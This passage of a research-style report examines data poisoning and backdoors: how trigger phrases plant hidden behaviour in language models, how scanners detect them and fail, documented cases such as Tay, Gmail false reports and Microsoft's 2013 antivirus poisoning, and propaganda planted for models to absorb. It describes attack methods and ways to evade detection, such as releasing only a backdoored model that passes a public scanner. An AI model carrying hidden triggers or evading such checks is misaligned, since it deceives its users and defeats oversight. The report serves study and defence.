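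The two studies show that people already write hostile text for machines to read, and that some of it ends up in an archive that developers train on. But these pages shouldn't be counted as poisoned training data. A model trained on a page containing "return random numbers" mostly learns that people write such sentences. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were also in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in a page's code, and a developer who trains only on the visible text would discard most of these. The backdoor documents that Souly and colleagues used contained no instructions, so a search for "ignore previous instructions" would have missed them all.

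### Why a backdoor is hard to find without its trigger

The other approach is to examine the finished model instead of the data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small model that learns to name a country's capital correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoning part of its training data makes the model agree with whatever the user suggests if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, it still tells a user who proposes Quito that the capital of Peru is Lima. A tester who didn't know the phrase could ask about every country and find nothing wrong.

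A tester cannot realistically find the trigger phrase by guessing. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences. Trying them all at a million a second would take about a year, and trying all five-token sequences would take about a billion years. The tester would also have to notice when a phrase had triggered the backdoor, which is easy if the model names the wrong capital city but much harder if it adds a subtle weakness to a long piece of code.

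Researchers have therefore looked for indirect signs. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded several years of this work through its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but in large models the signs of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion starts from a possible misbehaviour and searches for an input that would cause it. It was arguably more successful, but it needs far more computing power.

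Trigger inversion suits classifiers because they have only a few possible outputs to work back from. A language model can write almost anything, and its trigger may be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft report that backdoored models often memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner uses this by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and having it continue the text in 510 different ways. It then looks for recurring fragments and tests them as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the model's usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly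 each part of the input affects the rest, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase, since part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The team tested the scanner on 47 models with known backdoors. They had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two, copies of an earlier research experiment, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The results are no evidence of how many public models have backdoors, because the team did not survey them.

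The results may not carry over to other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that they already knew what the backdoor did and needed only to find the trigger, which could be a fact such as the year being 2028. Despite this large advantage, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

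Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files. Outsiders therefore can't use it on commercial chatbots that they reach only over the internet, which are the models most people use.

### Scans of public models

The biggest scans of Hugging Face have looked for malicious code that runs when somebody loads a model, which is a different problem from altered model behaviour. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports running 77,974 model files and flagging 23 as suspicious, and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four real malware samples. An analyst can usually tell whether code is malicious by working out what it does, but nobody can yet read a model's parameters in that way.

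Scans for altered behaviour have been tiny by comparison. *CLIBE* (2024) reports a scan, which it calls an initial attempt, of 49 language-processing models that had each been downloaded from Hugging Face more than 100 times in a month. Its detector was designed for triggers such as a writing style or a type of sentence, which have no fixed words to search for. The detector adjusts some of a model's parameters until the model puts a few examples in the wrong category, then checks how the model classifies other examples. A backdoored model tends to put these in the wrong category too, with unusually uniform confidence.

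The detector flagged three of the 49 models. False alarms alone could explain that number, because the detector wrongly flagged 7.5% of clean models in some laboratory tests, which would mean three or four out of 49. The researchers then tested the three models with sentences containing likely triggers. Two made few mistakes, but the third, which people used to detect abusive comments, misclassified 96% of the sentences in one test. People had downloaded that model more than 190,000 times in the previous month.

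The researchers only hypothesised that the model had a backdoor. If it did, anyone who knew the trigger could have got abuse past the filters of anyone relying on the model. The researchers reported it to Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested discussing it on the site's forum. They had no evidence of who might have planted a backdoor, or whether it came from poisoned data or direct changes to the parameters. Under the three-part test, the finding counts as a lead rather than a confirmed incident.

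Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 "natural" backdoors, weaknesses that an attacker could exploit like planted ones. Models can pick these up from accidental patterns in their data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. A detector of abusive comments might fail on strange sentences for a similar reason. Telling a natural backdoor from a planted one would probably require the training data or a record of how the developer made the model.

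False alarms become a bigger problem as scans get larger. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 public models have planted backdoors, and a scanner catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. It would find 9 backdoored models and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. Somebody would have to investigate every flagged model, usually without its training data.

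### What a clean scan rules out

A null result can limit how common poisoning is, provided that one knows how good the detector is. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor and s the share of backdoored models that the detector catches. A model picked at random then has a chance of p·s of being both backdoored and flagged. The chance that n models in a row all pass is

(1 − p·s)^n ≈ e^(−n·p·s)

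The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher value would make a completely clean result even less likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is where n·p·s = 3, which gives

p ≤ 3/(n·s)

| Models scanned, none flagged | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 50% | Detector catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.33% | 0.6% | 3% |
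| 10,000 | 0.033% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

If a detector catches one backdoor in ten and finds none in 10,000 models, up to 0.3% of models could still have one. Hugging Face had more than 800,000 models in 2024, and 0.3% of 800,000 is 2,400. For the 49 models in the *CLIBE* scan, the upper bound on the share with backdoors would be about 7%, even if all three warnings were false and the detector caught 90% of real backdoors. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Bullwinkel and colleagues had none on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

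The formula assumes that researchers pick models at random, but in practice they choose popular or recent ones. An attacker may prefer those models because they have more users, or avoid them because they get more scrutiny. A bound for popular models is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

The bound also assumes that s is known, which is the less justified of the two assumptions. Researchers measure s on backdoors that they or their colleagues have planted, and even there it varies a lot. *CLIBE* caught only 58% of the backdoored models with one difficult type of trigger, but all of them with some others. A real attacker can download a published scanner, test models on it and release only one that passes. Against such an attacker, s could be close to zero, which would make the bound useless however many models one scans.

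Even a good bound on prevalence may not be enough to judge the risk. One backdoored model in a hospital is serious however rare such models are, and 250 poisoned documents are a negligible share of any web crawl. Ruling out a single case among 800,000 models would require scanning all of them with a detector that never misses.

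## Reported attacks on systems that learn from their users

People who scan a finished model seldom have its training data. A company that runs a spam filter or an antivirus service is better placed to detect poisoning, because it collects the public's submissions, updates its system from them and can see what the new version does. Several companies have reported hostile submissions. The best-known case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but there is stronger evidence for a less famous attack on Microsoft's antivirus software in 2013.

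### Tay: learning or repeating?

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Users soon got it to post racist abuse and Holocaust denial, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

In its first statement, reproduced in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft called Tay "a machine learning project" and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". A spokesperson also complained of a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. In its official apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It admitted to "a critical oversight" and said that it was working on the vulnerability,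 but did not describe it. Hershkovitz, who puts Tay first among the real-world cases of poisoning, notes that Microsoft never disclosed the vulnerability.

Outsiders soon found a likely explanation in Tay's repeat function, which posted whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". Many of the most glaring examples came from this function, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Tay could also circle and caption a face in a picture, and people used this on a picture of Hitler. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reported evidence from tweets and 4chan that people were deliberately exploiting the repeat function.

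*Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, goes further, arguing that the function came from an old rule-based chatbot library and that Microsoft should have removed it during testing. If that explains the offensive posts, the trolls were just using a command, and Tay's parameters need not have changed. But the post infers this from Tay's public behaviour, and a chatbot with fixed commands can still learn from its users.

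The evidence that Tay learned to be offensive is thin. James Vincent of The Verge, quoted by Mind Matters (2018), wrote that many of the nastiest tweets were copied from users but that others came unprompted. In one harmless conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay mentioned Hitler in its answer. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) similarly describes Tay as repeating the trolls at first and then having "learned" to offend without them. But the Hitler remark could also have come from text that Microsoft had used to build Tay before the launch. One way to check would have been to ask the pre-launch version of Tay the same question, but only Microsoft could do that.

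Tay may also have saved users' phrases and reused them in later conversations without any change to its parameters, which would make the attack a case of retrieval poisoning.

MITRE, a US research organisation that publishes the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, combines the two main explanations. In its account, the attackers used the repeat function to fill Tay's training data with abuse, and Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users without prompting. This sequence would pass the three-part test if somebody could document it. However, Microsoft's apology, which MITRE lists as a reference, doesn't mention the repeat function or abuse entering Tay's training data.

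The Tay case still matters because the act was clearly hostile and Twitter users clearly saw hate speech. The dispute is about whether training had anything to do with it. Tay was the only case of poisoned training data among the six incidents that Tuovinen and Halunen accepted. If the trolls were only using a command, their search found no real case of data poisoning.

### False reports to Gmail

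Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

This is the same label flipping that let the prize scam through the toy filter. Bursztein doesn't say whether the false reports got into the training data or whether Gmail let more spam through as a result. The defences he recommends could stop such an attack. One is to limit how much any user can contribute. If 200 accounts each reported 500 spam messages as legitimate, they would produce 100,000 false labels, but a limit of ten reports per account would reduce that to 2,000. Bursztein also advises companies to compare each new version of a filter with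 the previous one on the same traffic, and to release it only if it correctly classifies a fixed set of known examples. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so skewing one classifier might not have let more spam through.

A filter that learns from its mail can fail badly without such defences. In a 2008 experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes spam filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

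Google noticed the four attempts because of their size, and smaller ones may be much harder to detect. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) demonstrated this with a security model that learned from 247 computers which programs normally start which others. The model gave unusual pairs of programs higher suspicion ratings, up to a maximum of 90. The researchers submitted 9,047 false records from one computer, about a tenth of what an average computer reported in a day. This lowered the rating of their target pair from 50 to 30. The effect on the model as a whole was small enough to pass for an ordinary change in how people used their computers.

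The Gmail case therefore counts as at least four attempted attacks, though Google presumably has records that would show whether any of them worked.

### Fake ratings and recommendations

Bursztein also treats fake ratings as a form of data poisoning. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein calls this an attempt and doesn't report whether the app's ranking fell.

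Fake ratings are data poisoning only if a model learns from them. Suppose an app has 10,000 ratings with an average of 4.5 stars, and attackers add 3,000 one-star ratings. The average falls to 3.7. If the store just ranks apps by that average, no model has learned from the fake ratings, and deleting them immediately restores the old score.

Many recommendation systems, however, use customers' behaviour to learn which products go together. Suppose 1,000 customers of an online shop have bought a popular kettle. Of these, 100 also bought toaster A and 20 bought toaster B, so the system recommends toaster A to the next person who buys the kettle. Someone then creates 150 accounts and uses each one to buy the kettle and toaster B. Of the 1,150 kettle buyers, 170 (15%) have now bought toaster B and 100 (9%) have bought toaster A, so the system recommends toaster B. This is targeted poisoning, because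 the fake purchases are training examples.

To confirm a real case, the shop could retrain its system without the fake accounts and see whether the recommendations changed. Counts of the fake reviews a company deletes, or of the sellers it catches buying them, are evidence only of hostile acts. It can also be hard to tell who is responsible, since the maker of toaster B may know nothing about the 150 accounts. Bursztein reports countless cases in which attackers boosted somebody else's legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get Google to penalise an innocent person.

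### How Microsoft's antivirus software came to block printer files

Antivirus programs recognise malicious files partly by signatures, patterns taken from known malicious files. By 2013 there were so many new files that antivirus companies had automated much of the work of producing signatures. Microsoft's system collected samples from customers and other companies and analysed them, taking account of other companies' verdicts. It then generated signatures for customers' computers from the samples it classified as malicious. Anyone who could supply samples therefore had some influence over what the product blocked.

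On 7 March 2013, the product began to treat three harmless programs as malicious: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013), a conference abstract by two Microsoft employees, reports that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours. It then found that, the day before the errors began, someone had "poisoned" its systems, in Jia and Batchelder's word, with hundreds of specially made files.

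Batchelder and Jia's slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), describe how an attacker took clean files and inserted fragments of the signatures that Microsoft and other companies used to detect malware. The attacker uploaded the files to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products and shares them with the antivirus companies. The uploads came through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Microsoft's system mistook the files for disguised malware and wrote a signature based on the clean part of the file. The signature also matched the genuine program, so customers' computers blocked that program. At least one of Microsoft's partners made the same mistake by copying a signature.

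Microsoft counted about 300 of these files between 6 March and 12 April. A second series, of about 2,000 files of meaningless data, began on 29 April and was still going on in October. Batchelder and Jia thought that the attacker was now looking for weaknesses in the signatures. Some signatures identified a file by a short checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which two different files could share. One junk file had the same checksum as a harmless program and almost caused another false detection. Two of the attacker's files reached a collection that the testing organisation AV-Test used to compare antivirus products, so a company could have lost marks for failing to block a harmless file.

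Microsoft changed its system to recognise clean files with inserted fragments and to require a stronger match before using the weaker signatures. Microsoft also searched the previous three months for signs that someone had used the second weakness against a specific victim, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

The evidence for this case is unusually good because the company that ran the system had the hostile files, knew how they had got in and could connect them with particular errors on customers' computers. It is unclear whether the system used machine learning. Batchelder and Jia describe automatic classification and signature writing, but they don't say whether any part of the system was a trained model, so it may have followed rules that programmers had written.

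There is good precedent for counting Microsoft's case anyway. The 2006 attack that Vassilev and colleagues call the first known poisoning attack also targeted a program that wrote signatures from examples. By that standard, Microsoft's case meets all three parts of the test, and there was also harm. Someone who reserves the term "data poisoning" for models with trained parameters would leave it out until Microsoft says more about the system.

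### The allegation against Kaspersky

Microsoft didn't try to find the attacker. According to Reuters, Dennis Batchelder, who directed its antimalware research, told his staff not to, saying "It doesn't really matter who it was". In August 2015, Reuters published an allegation that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had spent years tricking rivals into blocking harmless files.

Two former Kaspersky employees, who did not want to be named, alleged that the company's engineers studied rivals' software, added bad code to common programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. The campaign allegedly lasted more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013, and its targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They also said that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered some of the attacks, partly because he thought smaller rivals were copying his company's work.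 They declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer files.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false", but acknowledged that in 2010 it had uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal as an experiment. Reuters reports 10 files and says that Kaspersky labelled them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous too. The experiment is closer to label flipping than to what happened at Microsoft, because Kaspersky supplied a false verdict and the other companies copied it. Kaspersky published the results and gave the samples to journalists, so the experiment was a demonstration.

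Two weeks after its first report, Reuters described emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky apparently wrote of a growing desire to "smack them with their falses", meaning false detections. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails "may not be legitimate". Even if they are genuine, they don't show that anyone acted on that desire.

Boris Sharov, head of the rival Russian company Dr.Web, also had doubts about the allegation. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, that Dr.Web had run a similar test with slightly modified clean files. Dr.Web told the testing laboratory that the files were harmless, but seven products flagged them at once and half of the products did so a week later. Sharov questioned the timing of the allegation, which came as relations between the United States and Russia were worsening. He also argued that such an attack would work only on companies that didn't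 analyse files properly themselves. Microsoft's experience casts doubt on this argument, because the attack worked even though Microsoft had its own analysis system and a process for checking signatures.

There is much better evidence that somebody was attacking the antivirus industry. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found a large range of altered network drivers, with copies for different languages. Its chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Kaspersky said that it was also a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party got it to block files from the Chinese company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. It also said that the leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin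 in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, and that nobody had established who was responsible.

The dispute over Kaspersky doesn't weaken the Microsoft case, because the three-part test requires evidence of a hostile act but doesn't require identifying the attacker. The companies' accounts also don't establish that there was only one attacker. AVG's last wave came at about the time Microsoft's troubles began, and the files the companies described were not all the same kind.

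### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE lists a later case, dated only to 2020, as "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The samples contained equivalent text, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same creation time. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool to generate many variants automatically from one piece of ransomware.

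Most of the variants didn't run, but several antivirus companies classified them as the same family. MITRE concludes that the samples "poisoned the dataset" that machine-learning models used to recognise this ransomware. It lists the case as an incident by an unknown actor and gives no references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another public database, repeats MITRE's description without adding evidence.

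It isn't clear that the companies made a mistake, because a broken copy of a piece of ransomware still comes from that ransomware, and an antivirus company might reasonably give it the same name. At Microsoft, by contrast, the product blocked software that people were using. MITRE gives no example from the 2020 case of a model that trained on the variants and then missed real ransomware or blocked a harmless file. Without such an example, the case is at most an attempt at poisoning. It may not have been even an attempt, since a person testing the tool might have produced the same pattern, and MITRE reports nothing about the sender's purpose.

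### The cases compared

"Disputed" in this table means that the available accounts conflict on a fact that the test depends on.

| Case | Hostile act | Entry into training | Effect on the deployed system | Harm | Who attests it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes: users deliberately drew out abuse | Not shown | Offensive tweets, perhaps only from a repeat command | Users saw hate speech | Microsoft for the attack; BuzzFeed News and bloggers for the repeat command | Disputed |
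| Gmail, 2017–18 | Yes: mass false "not spam" reports | Not stated | None reported | None reported | Bursztein | Attempt |
| CNN app, 2017 | Yes: thousands of one-star ratings | No trained model identified | None reported | None reported | Bursztein | Attempt, possibly not poisoning |
| Microsoft antivirus, 2013 | Yes: altered clean files | Yes, into automatic classification and signature writing | Harmless programs blocked | Hundreds of thousands of customers affected | Batchelder and Jia | Confirmed, if automatic signature writing counts as learning |
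| Kaspersky as victim, 2012 | Reported: files from an unknown source | Not described | False detections reported, without technical detail | Not stated | Kaspersky Lab | Attempt |
| Kaspersky as attacker, to 2013 | Alleged and denied | No specific attack described | No specific attack described | Alleged damage to rivals' customers | Two unnamed former employees, through Reuters | Disputed |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal, 2020 | Altered samples; purpose unknown | Stated without supporting evidence | Broken files classified as ransomware; no later error shown | None reported | McAfee, through MITRE | Attempt at most |

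## Content planted on the web for language models to absorb

Microsoft and Google could inspect the hostile files and false reports that people sent to their systems. But outsiders can only count the articles people plant on the web for language models to learn from, and seldom know which ones a model trained on. The best-known campaign of this kind uses the Pravda network, a group of Russian propaganda websites named after the Russian word for "truth".

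### The Pravda network

The French government agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report, *Portal Kombat* (2024), describes 193 connected websites with no original articles. The operators copied posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translated them with software, which in one French article turned the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "The Column". The five sites aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023.

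The five sites had few readers, averaging about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. But the operators had designed them to rank well in search engines, and the French site appeared at the top of Google's results for some narrow searches about current events. VIGINUM interpreted this as a way to reach a wide audience.

The network kept growing, and *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes several hundred sites that seemed to run automatically. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because so few people read the sites, the nonprofit suggested that the articles were meant for language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

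The evidence for this intention is good but circumstantial. At a Moscow conference in January 2025, the American propagandist John Mark Dougan said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread some of Dougan's stories, but a company in Russian-occupied Crimea called TigerWeb administers it, so his speech is weaker evidence of what the operators want than if he ran it. Flooding the web could also serve other purposes, such as making a claim more believable to people who see it in several places.

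Links to the network's sites also appear on Wikipedia, which most developers of language models use as training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, counts 1,907 such links on 1,672 pages. Russian pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian pages 580 and English pages 133. A model trained on one of these pages is exposed to the sentence that the link supports, but not to the linked article. Some of those sentences may be false, but many of the pages were ordinary biographies, and an editor may have added a link without knowing what the site was.

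### Why tests of chatbots disagree

Much of the alarm about the network comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chose 15 false claims the network had spread. It tested ten chatbots on each claim with an innocent question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a deliberate attempt to get misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (34%) repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

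Some of NewsGuard's examples must have come from live search, although its word "infected" suggests a lasting change to the models. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. No company could realistically have trained a model on the article and released it in that time.

Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and five were about obscure claims from Pravda articles. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four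 of these used the links to support a falsehood.

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions and the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a plain "yes" or "no" and didn't try to trick the chatbots. They counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the claim, whereas NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in answer to 5% of innocent questions, 30% of leading ones and 65% of malicious ones. It would average 33% across the three types, but 5% on a test with only innocent questions. NewsGuard didn't publish its results by type of question, so nobody can check whether this is what happened.

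Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to "data voids", topics that reliable sources hardly cover. The questions about well-known claims produced no links to Pravda. The links came from NewsGuard's questions and the obscure ones, for which a search engine may have found little else.

This explains the links well, but it is a weaker argument against deliberate manipulation. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many data voids whether or not it targets them. Alyukov and colleagues admit that a campaign could target such gaps, but they think Pravda's output is too indiscriminate for that. Their evidence on links also can't show what the models learned in training, because chatbots normally find links through search. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Those errors might have come from other websites, training or fabrication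 by the model.

Researchers have since run several larger or newer tests. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to ask six chatbots 30 questions about recent claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims. NPR also checked ordinary search engines, which earlier tests had not done. The search engines left false claims unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

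The think tank Demos tested how five language models responded to claims from a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly refuted them.

The highest rate comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, which tracks disinformation online. The organization tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated contested or false claims in about seven out of ten answers.

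| Test | Answers | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 from 10 chatbots | 15 Pravda claims; innocent, leading and malicious wording | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from 4 chatbots | 13 yes-or-no questions | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NPR | 180 from 6 chatbots | 15 recent claims from three countries; neutral and leading wording | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |
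| Demos | 3,000 from 5 models | Claims from one Russian front organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | 128 from each of 2 models | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |

These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that chatbots got worse between 2025 and 2026. GDI's result fits the data-void explanation because GDI deliberately picked the topics on which a chatbot is most likely to fail. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) used a much larger automated test and found that leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less often than previous work had suggested. The rates were lower still for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute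 the earlier, higher figures mainly to small samples.

The language of the question also matters. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. An answer can cite a source without endorsing its claims, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants search. Among the tests in the table that report their language, most used English, which may have made the chatbots look better than they are for Russian speakers.

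Repeating an old test is less informative than it seems, because publicity changes the result. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's questions, which were well known by then, on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both rejected the false claims and linked to fact-checkers. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that its search engine had failed, the search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them.

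### Pravda articles in training data

A first step in learning whether the network has affected a model's training is to look for its articles in the data that developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in one release, they would be one page in 50,000. They could still be a large share of a model's training data on an obscure topic.

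*The Digital Poisoners*, a blog post by Brandizzi, a developer of language models, reports a far higher count of nearly 2 million documents in 2024, from a list of 306 domains and excluding English. This is probably a large overestimate of the propaganda, since Brandizzi judged only 2.68% of the documents to be "hardcore propaganda". About a third of all the documents were in Slovak and a third in Ukrainian. Slovakia and Ukraine both have well-known newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the count may include some ordinary journalism.

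Brandizzi also found 28,918 documents from these domains in Nemotron, a dataset that Nvidia had filtered for training language models. If 2.68% of those were hardcore propaganda too, that would be about 775 documents. Any developer who trained on all of Nemotron without more filtering would have included them. Some developers do filter. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes removing the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. The model's developers believed they were the first to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way.

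DFRLab also tested what a model had learned by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model was Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had no post-training. It reproduced almost word for word the rest of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

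Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. The archive had saved empty pages from a group of pro-Chinese sites, because those sites loaded their text with a script, which Common Crawl's program doesn't run.

The test could not cover Pravda, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab nevertheless says that LLM training data "has already been compromised". Hershkovitz more cautiously writes only that the content "may later be scraped". The RT article does show that propaganda can get through a large developer's filters, but a model that can recite an article may still describe it as false when asked.

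There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects models. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training. These articles made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models were more favourable to governments when prompted in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Commercial chatbots also gave more positive answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, but the researchers concluded from six studies that state control of the media influences models through their training data.

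So a government can probably change a model's answers by producing enough text. This doesn't show that the Pravda network has done so, since a state broadcaster may have spent decades producing a large share of the text in a language. State media counts as data poisoning only if someone publishes it to change models. The network probably has that aim, and its articles have reached at least one dataset made for training. Nobody has shown that they changed a deployed model, so the campaign counts as an attempt under the three-part test.

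### Poisoning as protest

Opponents of AI have been more open about their aims. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, alters pictures in ways that people hardly notice. An image generator trained on many such pictures learns false associations, such as linking the word "dog" to pictures of cats. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt the images that Stable Diffusion XL produced for one prompt.

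The researchers chose what their model trained on, but artists can't control whether enough altered pictures of the same thing get through a developer's filters. There is no clear public evidence that Nightshade has made any commercial image generator worse. A small effect would be hard for outsiders to notice, since it might appear only when prompts contain certain words.

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, targets language models. According to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), its organisers want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. They supply links that website owners can hide in their pages. Programs collecting training data follow the links and receive computer code full of errors. An anonymous member told the technology site The Register that the organisers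 work for major US AI companies.

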